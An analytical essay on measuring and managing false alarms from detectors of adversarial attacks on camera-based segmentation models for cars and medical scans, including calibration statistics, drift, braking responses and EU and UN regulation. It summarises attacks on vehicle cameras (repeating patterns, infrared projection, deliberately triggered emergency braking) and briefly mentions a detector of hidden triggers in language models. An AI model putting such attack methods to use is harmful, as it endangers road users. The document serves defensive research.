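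SAEgis sets τ from 100 clean images, two of which score above it. The study describes this as a guarantee that the detector will flag at most 2% of clean images, but the guarantee holds only for those 100 images. A different 100 images would have given a different threshold, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 7.0%, or between about 670 and 7,600 false alarms an hour on the camera. *PASA* (2024), another study of whole-image classifiers, warns that a detector is very unlikely to have the same false-positive rate on test images as on the images used to set its threshold.

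If τ is the $k$-th highest of $n$ clean scores, a new clean image is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and it triggers an alarm if it lands in the top $k$. The expected false-positive rate is therefore $k/(n+1)$. Even with τ at the highest clean score, an expected rate of 1 in 108,000 requires 107,999 clean images. With the 500 Cityscapes validation images, the lowest expected rate is 1 in 501, or about 216 false alarms an hour.

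### What a clean test can prove

Testing the finished detector runs into the same limit. The calculation behind the earlier limit of 26% for 10 clean images works for any number $n$ of independent images without a false alarm, and gives a 95% upper bound $p$ on the false-positive rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that didn't occur in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. For a detector that raised no false alarms in its test, it gives:

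| Independent clean images | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | False alarms an hour at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 648 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 108 |
| 324,000 | 0.0009% | 1 |

So a perfect score on all 500 Cityscapes validation images is compatible with a false alarm every six seconds. The ship study's 14 false alarms in 3,000 are also compatible with a wide range, from about 275 to 845 an hour. If the large test produces a single false alarm, the number of images needed to support a rate of one an hour rises from 324,000 to about 512,000.

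The rule of three depends on the samples being independent as well as on how many there are. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for attacks on the cameras of a simulated self-driving car, which steers directly from its sensors instead of using a separate segmentation model. The detector compares three overlapping camera views across two successive time steps. It flagged none of 1,780 benign samples, which would put an upper bound of 0.17% on the false-positive rate if those samples were independent.

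But the benign samples include pairs in which only the later frame was clean. The class sizes fit a design in which each of 445 moments on a single route supplied one pair of clean frames and three pairs with an attacked earlier frame. If the samples were made that way, only 445 benign ones resemble ordinary driving, and the bound rises to 0.67%. Even those all come from the same route, with the same simulated town, weather and light.

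Neighbouring video frames are far more alike. If the detector mistakes the texture of a gravel drive for an attack, it will probably do so in every frame until the drive leaves the picture. A standard correction shows how much this reduces the evidence. If the correlation between the alarms in two frames is $\rho^k$ when they are $k$ frames apart, then for estimating the average rate, $n$ frames are worth about

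$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.98, an hour of video is worth about 1,090 independent frames instead of 108,000. Collecting the equivalent of 324,000 would take almost 300 hours of clean driving instead of three.

False alarms can also be counted per drive instead of per frame. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) takes this approach to robots that may fail at a task. It uses complete successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of a run, and limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm. This guarantee requires new runs to resemble the earlier ones, but it holds however similar the frames within a run are. For a car, a developer could more simply record the highest score in each of 19 clean drives and set τ to the highest of those scores. On average, one new clean drive in 20 would then contain a false alarm, if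 the drives are similar in length and conditions.

### Waiting for several frames

Requiring several flagged frames in a row before sounding the alarm may be a simple way to reduce false alarms. If false alarms in different frames were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.0047³, or about one in ten million. The 504 false alarms an hour would fall to one every 91 hours.

Real false alarms come in bursts. Suppose that once the detector has wrongly flagged a frame, it flags the next one with a probability of 0.9. The same 504 flagged frames then form about 50 bursts an hour, averaging ten frames each. Counting each burst as one alarm, the effect of waiting is:

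| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms an hour, independent frames | False alarms an hour, bursts | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 504 | 50 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.01 | 41 | 0.07 s | 0.9 m |
| 10 | practically none | 20 | 0.30 s | 4.2 m |
| 30 | practically none | 2.4 | 0.97 s | 13 m |
| 39 | practically none | 0.9 | 1.27 s | 18 m |

If the detector flags every attacked frame, the delay is the time between the first flagged frame and the alarm. Each missed frame restarts the count, so at 90% detection per frame, with independent misses, it would take an average of 20 seconds to flag 39 frames in a row. Requiring only 20 of the last 30 frames to be flagged would usually sound the alarm within a second despite the misses, but with these bursts it would cause about seven false alarms an hour.

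Waiting for a detection to persist over several consecutive frames before confirming it has worked well for ordinary events. According to *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), this was the main reason a fire detector's false-alarm rate fell from 52% to 4%. But an attacker can deliberately leave some frames clean so that the detection doesn't persist long enough to be confirmed.

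Sahu and colleagues found that attacks on isolated frames can still be dangerous. Their simulation ran at 20 steps per second. When they blurred the camera images at only every eleventh step, about twice a second, the driving score of one system, Transfuser, fell from 100 to 36. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. If the detector flagged only the blurred frames, a rule that requires two or more flagged frames in a row would never respond to this attack. The individual scores are noisy, and the other system, Interfuser, sometimes drove better under attack than without one, but Transfuser scored no higher than 60 under any of the attacks at this interval.

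Counting flagged frames without requiring them to be consecutive would help against such an attack. *PAT* (2021) treats a video as attacked if the detector flags at least three of its frames. That suits short clips, but a camera runs continuously, and at 504 false alarms an hour, false alarms alone would bring the count to three in about 21 seconds. The operator therefore has to count over a limited window. In a 100-frame window, an attack on every eleventh frame produces about nine flagged frames, roughly as many as one ordinary burst of false alarms. The operator could tell the two apart by the spacing of the flagged frames, but the attacker could change that spacing.

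Some detectors combine frames before they compute a score. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses the estimated motion between frames to predict the current frame from earlier ones, then checks whether the model gives the same output for the predicted and real frames. On video segmentation, its AUROC was 100% in every test, whether it used one, three or five earlier frames. The attacks replaced the entire map with stripes, lettering or systematically wrong classes, so the tests don't show whether the method would detect an attack that removed one pedestrian. The paper also rounds its results to whole percentages and gives no false-positive rate. An AUROC of 99.5% would round to 100%, yet a detector with that score could miss every attack until its threshold was loose enough to cause 540 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second. The method may also be too slow for a camera at that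 frame rate, which allows 0.033 seconds per frame, because its reported detection time is 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

*USAD* (2026) goes further by making one decision per 40-frame clip. On videos of human actions, it caught 81.5% of attacked clips with a false-positive rate of 0.0%. Forty frames take 1.3 seconds, so a camera would need 2,700 decisions an hour instead of 108,000, and the same false-positive rate would cause far fewer alarms. But the method compares each clip with clean frames from videos of the same class. A car has no such reference for a street it has never driven down, and the test might respond to the change of scene.

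Extra frames add little when they repeat the same information. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a laser-based object detector had missed an object. At the threshold that caught 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor wrongly flagged 82.6% of the other frames when it used one frame and 77.4% when it used eight frames spanning 3.5 seconds. The study used a different sensor and task and included no attacks, but it suggests that eight frames may help much less than eight independent measurements would.

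### When the weather changes

A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only while clean images resemble those the developer used to set it. One version of SAEgis flagged two of 100 clean images, as intended, when tested on ordinary photographs like those used to calibrate it. With the same threshold, it flagged about 41 of 100 clean medical images, a figure derived from its published precision and recall. On the camera, that would raise false alarms from 2,160 an hour to about 44,000.

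Clean medical images activated more of the features that SAEgis associates with attacks, which pushed them over the threshold. Another version, which had selected its features using a different attack, gave medical images lower scores, so it raised only about one false alarm in 100 clean images but missed 34% of the attacks. An unchanged alarm rate therefore doesn't prove that the detector still works. Combining features from three layers reduced the errors, but in the case with 41 false alarms, about 13 remained.

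Many changes in a camera's conditions can cause such a shift. Fog smooths the image, rain on the lens blurs parts of it, and a new lens may bring out finer detail. Another city can have different road surfaces and vegetation. Darkness usually increases sensor noise, which could also trigger the detector. Klingner and colleagues' detector flagged 49% of Cityscapes images with added Gaussian noise at strength 2 and 99% at strength 4. They counted these flags as correct detections, but an operator who wants alerts only for attacks would consider them false alarms, and could get them every evening.

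Low false-positive rates are especially fragile. If clean scores follow a bell curve, a shift of its mean towards the threshold has these effects:

| False alarms an hour at calibration | After a shift of half a standard deviation | After a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,160 | 6,500 | 15,800 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 |

The stricter threshold still causes far fewer alarms, but their number grows 56-fold, compared with sevenfold at the looser threshold. If the scores of attacked and clean images shift by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect for a detector of hidden triggers in language models. The detector's AUROC was between 0.965 and 1.000 on conversations, mathematics and programming, but a threshold set on one kind of text could be badly wrong for another. *SpecGuard* recommends keeping the detector and resetting the threshold on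 inputs typical of where it will run.

To measure a detector's false-positive rate on a running camera, the developer needs clean frames from day and night, rain and fog, and every lens model and city in use. The developer can then report a separate rate for each condition, since the average over a mostly sunny year could be low even if the detector often flags clean frames in fog. The developer can also set a separate threshold for each condition, but each threshold requires its own large set of clean images, and a higher threshold at night gives attackers their best chance of evading detection then.

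When nearly all frames are clean, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of flagged frames is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. The operator can track changes in the number of alarms by hour, weather and software version. If independent bursts of alarms average 50 an hour, chance alone would put most hours between about 36 and 64, so 60 bursts in one hour mean little, but 60 every hour for a day are good evidence of a shift. Someone should also look at a sample of the flagged frames. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as true ones, and doing so for a camera might show that most of them come from one tunnel or one dirty lens.

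Automatic tests for drift also raise false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-positive rate would report nonexistent drift about 1.2 times a day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared five common tests over simulated 30-day periods, using census data instead of images. Dividing the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms, but often made the tests slower to detect real drift or more likely to miss it. For hourly tests over 30 days, this correction would lower the permitted rate per test from 5% to 0.007%.

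*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a method for continuously monitoring changes in how well a model's predicted probabilities match outcomes. The method detected 96.2% of cases of gradual drift, but with a mean delay of 1,919 observations. It also responds to improvements as well as deterioration, so someone still has to find out what changed. Using it on a camera would require knowing which frames were really attacked, whereas counting alarms requires no labels.

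Once the rate has drifted, the operator can correct it by recalculating τ from recent frames, but doing this automatically is risky because some of those frames may have been attacked. If someone adds a universal perturbation to the feed of a fixed surveillance camera and leaves it there, the alarm rate jumps, the system raises τ to bring the rate back to 2%, and most attacked frames then pass as clean. An attacker could also avoid the jump by increasing the perturbation a little each day. The operator should therefore recalibrate only on frames known to be clean, such as those from a test drive with a camera and computer that engineers have just inspected, and keep the old threshold for comparison.

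## What should the system do when the alarm sounds?

A detector prevents harm only if the system or a person responds to its alarms. When an alarm is false, some responses do almost no harm, while others can cause an accident. A car has to respond within a fraction of a second, but a hospital that uses a segmentation model to outline tumours in stored scans can wait for someone to look at the image.

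### Five responses and their costs

| Response | False alarm in a moving car | False alarm on a stored scan |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the image | The car plans its path from older images | The scan has no automatic outline until someone processes it again |
| Rely on other data | The car has a coarser picture of the street | Someone fetches the original file or an earlier scan to compare |
| Slow down | Delay, and a risk that the car behind runs into it | Does not apply |
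| Hand over to a person | An interruption, perhaps at a bad moment | A radiologist draws the outline by hand |
| Only log the event | Storage space | Storage space |

Dropping flagged frames is reasonable if the alarms are brief. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car that drops ten frames in a row travels 4.6 metres without a new image. But if an attack lasts ten seconds and the detector flags every frame, the car travels 139 metres without a new image, and the attacker has made the camera useless without having to fool the segmentation model.

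Other data helps only if the attack hasn't affected it too. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car that switches from its neural networks to a geometry-based method of finding objects when a monitor detects something unlike the training data. Noise computed against a neural network should have little effect on the geometry-based method, but the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar objects, not attacks.

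Braking can prevent a collision if the alarm comes early enough. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested this in simulation, using a monitor for a vehicle's navigation system rather than an attack detector. The researchers replayed 85 scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the vehicle avoided the collision in 82 of them. They did not test the same braking at other times, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the monitor's timing. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which both the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affected safety after a fault.

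Handing over to a person takes time, and the person may not be paying attention. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a UN technical regulation that requires a system relying on a human fallback to check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe state. No driver would put up with this procedure 504 times an hour, the false alarm rate in the earlier example.

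Logging takes little storage, since 504 uncompressed Cityscapes-sized frames an hour add up to about 3.2 gigabytes. Engineers can use the saved frames to find out what set off the detector, but logging doesn't protect a pedestrian who is in front of the car when the alarm sounds.

Alarms are less disruptive when the scan is stored. If a hospital processes 200 scans a day and the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.47% per scan, staff have to deal with about one false alarm a day. But if the detector checks each slice separately and each scan has 200 slices, the same rate per slice gives almost one false alarm per scan.

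### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let $C_F$ be the cost of responding to a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that an attack does if the system doesn't respond. Assume for now that responding averts the whole harm. Acting on an alarm then pays if the expected harm averted exceeds the expected cost of a needless response:

$$P(\text{attacked}\mid\text{alarm})\; C_M \;>\; P(\text{clean}\mid\text{alarm})\; C_F .$$

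By Bayes' rule, the two probabilities are in the proportion π·TPR to (1−π)·FPR, where π is the base rate. Substituting these and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} \;>\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M} .$$

The left side depends on the detector, and the right side on how common attacks are and what the errors cost. The ship classifier for FGSM flagged 2,994 of 3,000 attacked images and 14 of 3,000 clean ones, so its ratio is 2,994 / 14, or 214. With a base rate of one in a million:

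- If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the right side is about 100. Acting pays, because 214 is more than 100.
- If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, the right side is about 1,000, and acting doesn't pay.

Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 4,700 times as much as a false alarm. If one false alarm costs one unit, the false alarms in a million frames cost 4,667 units. Acting on every alarm in those frames prevents 9,980 units of loss if a miss costs 10,000 units, but only 998 if a miss costs 1,000.

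Few responses prevent all of the harm. If a response prevents only a share $a$ of it, $aC_M$ replaces $C_M$. In the first case, acting is then worthwhile only if $a$ is at least 47%. Full braking might well achieve that for a hidden pedestrian, but a slight reduction in speed might not. Each response therefore needs its own calculation, with its own $a$ and $C_F$.

The rates and the harms must also be measured in the same unit. The example counts single frames, but an accident results from an attack that may last for hundreds of frames. Suppose each attack lasts 300 frames, false alarms come in bursts of ten, and the car brakes once per burst. With the same base rate, there are 140,000 false bursts for every attack. Even if the detector catches every attack, braking on an alarm is justified only if a miss does at least 140,000 times as much harm as one needless braking, up from 4,700 times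 in the single-frame example.

TPR/FPR describes all alarms together, and an image that barely crosses the threshold is much weaker evidence of an attack than the average alarm. In the earlier example, clean scores follow a bell curve around 0 and a strong attack shifts the curve to 4, so a threshold of 1.64 gives a ratio of about 20. But a clean image is about four times as likely as an attacked one to score very close to 1.64, while an attacked image is about 3,000 times as likely as a clean one to score very close to 4.

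If one image in a million is attacked and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, braking is worthwhile only for scores above 3.73, which 61% of attacked images reach. A system that keeps the detector's score could therefore log images that score between 1.64 and 3.73 and brake only for higher scores. In this example, only about one clean image in 10,000 scores above 3.73, so a developer needs a very large set of clean images to check whether real scores behave this way.

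The same rule favours acting on alarms much more often for medical scans. Suppose that one scan in 100,000 has been tampered with, the detector's ratio is again 214, and a false alarm takes five minutes of a radiologist's time. A second look is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than losing 39 hours of the radiologist's time, as a missed tumour surely would. But the ratio of 214 comes from satellite images, so the hospital would have to measure its own on scans.

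Nobody knows π for either case, but a developer can still use the rule to calculate how common attacks would have to be before braking made sense, and then judge whether that rate is believable.

### Triggering the alarm on purpose

If a car brakes at every alarm, anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop the car. This is easier than the attack the detector was meant to prevent, since the attacker doesn't have to fool the segmentation model or avoid detection. Ordinary noise may be enough to trigger the alarm, as it was for Klingner and colleagues' detector.

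An informed attacker can also compute a perturbation that raises the detector's score, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did to make whole-image detectors score familiar images as unfamiliar.

The rule for acting treats the false-positive rate as fixed, so it doesn't account for false alarms that someone triggers deliberately. In the case where acting is worthwhile, the net gain is 9,980 − 4,667 = 5,313 units per million frames. If someone triggers needless responses on another 5,313 frames, about three minutes of video in more than nine hours, that gain is lost.

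A developer can limit the damage by making the first response mild, such as easing off the accelerator, and braking hard only when a second sensor also reports a problem. Capping the number of responses is riskier, because if a car ignores its detector after three alarms in an hour, an attacker can trigger three alarms and then begin the real attack.

An alarm wired to the brakes would give attackers a way to make a vehicle brake suddenly. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images taken side by side. In a test in a real driving setting, a half-second attack made an obstacle appear closer than it was and triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework, though no attack detector was involved. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns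 can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, warned that unexpected hard braking could endanger the vehicles behind.

At 30 frames per second, a half-second disturbance lasts 15 frames. A detector that waits for ten flagged frames in a row would respond to it, but one that waits for 39, as in the earlier example for reducing false alarms, would not.

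### Patterns and light instead of pixel noise

To add FGSM or PGD noise to the images from a running camera, an attacker usually needs access to the image data between the sensor and the segmentation model. Someone with that access may have simpler options, such as replacing the whole image or switching off the detector.

A simpler defence against this kind of tampering is to have the camera sign each image cryptographically. The computer can then check the signature and reject any image that has changed since. Unlike a detector, this check doesn't depend on the strength or texture of the noise, and fog doesn't set it off. It suits medical scans especially well, because they pass through networks and archives before anyone reads them. It can't reveal changes made before the camera signs the image, or anything that an attacker does to the scene itself.

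Attacks on the scene often look nothing like the noise in a detector's training set. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used simple repeating patterns, without any adversarial machine learning. On one commercial stereo camera, these patterns could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They affected traditional distance-matching algorithms as well as neural networks, so switching from one method to the other wouldn't necessarily help. Rampazzi noted that such patterns occur naturally, for example on fences, so an alarm would have to respond to dangerous distance errors whether or not anyone caused them deliberately. The researchers found existing defences ineffective and developed their own, which uses similarity scores between the camera's two images to find and suppress false distances.

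*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that projects light onto a traffic sign. People can't see the light, but many car cameras record it. The light made a model classify the sign as a different one or fail to detect it. The attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of the frames recorded from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. An infrared filter on the camera would block the light, but the camera would then work less well in the dark.

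Their detector relies on a feature of this particular attack. The projected pattern adds edges and shapes to a sign that normally has few. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, divides the image of the sign into separate shapes, and the detector raises an alarm if it counts more than a threshold number. The model under protection recognises signs and doesn't label streets pixel by pixel. The results were:

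| Test images | Clean | Attacked | Threshold | Clean images flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera standing still | 54 | 400 | 22 shapes | 0% | 2.1% |
| Camera in a moving car | 476 | 1,158 | 9 shapes | 3.4% | 25.3% |

(The share of clean images flagged assumes that every error on a clean image was a false alarm, which agrees with the other published figures.)

Zimmer and colleagues report an equal error rate of about 2% when the camera is still, meaning the detector misses about 2% of attacks and flags about 2% of clean images. But they tested only 54 clean images, so even if the detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%. They also chose each threshold using the test images.

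The results from the moving car matter more for driving. In those results, the ratio of true positives to false positives is about 22, a tenth of the ship classifier's. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to signs up to 30 metres away, which are small in the image and hard to divide into shapes. This would also explain why the best threshold fell from 22 shapes to 9. A car would need a threshold that changes with the size of the sign.

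The method suits traffic signs because they are visually simple. An ordinary street contains many shapes, and their number varies from place to place, so counting them would be a poor way to detect an attack on the whole frame. To protect a segmentation model against projected light, a developer would need a different feature or training images recorded under such an attack.

### What the rules ask for

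*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name and requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate and doesn't require a separate detector, so a provider could argue that a more robust segmentation model or a signature check is the appropriate measure.

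These obligations don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date covers software for segmenting medical scans that counts as high-risk because medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Commission can also limit requirements such as Article 15 where product law already gives equal protection. Most systems sold before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

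Cars are largely outside the Act. The annex reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the EU's two main vehicle approval laws among the product laws. Only a few provisions of the amended Act apply to their group, and Article 15 isn't one of them. The Act affects cars indirectly, through future EU vehicle rules on AI safety components, which must take the high-risk requirements "into account" under the European Commission's *Article 109*. This provision has applied since 27 July 2026, but it places no duty on manufacturers until the Commission writes such rules.

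Vehicle cybersecurity has its own regulation, which already applies. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's economic commission for Europe, requires manufacturers to take measures that:

- detect and prevent cyber-attacks on their vehicles;
- help the manufacturer to monitor threats and weaknesses;
- provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks.

A detector that only logs events could contribute to the last two. Manufacturers must also report their monitoring findings at least once a year.

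The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, such as by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. It doesn't mention camera images or adversarial examples, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. One of its suggested remedies is to compare data from different sources, and it requires vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages they receive. The text doesn't make clear whether a pattern projected onto a real object counts as a cyber-attack. Like Article 15, the regulation sets no error rates.

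In June 2026, UN members adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. According to UN News (2026), the rules require audited safety management over a system's whole life and continuous monitoring of its performance on the road. If manufacturers install a detector and report its alarms, that monitoring could show how often it raises false alarms in ordinary traffic.

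### Evidence of use

The research and regulations discussed above contain no documented deployment of a separately trained attack detector on a segmentation model. Researchers tested these detectors on stored images and video, although Bouhlal and Brust came somewhat closer to a product by running their ship model on a computer suited to drones.

Zimmer and colleagues reported their attack and proposed defence to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi. They experimented only on open-source models, so their results don't show how a manufacturer's complete system would respond, or whether any of these companies adopted the detector. A manufacturer could also use a detector and keep it secret.
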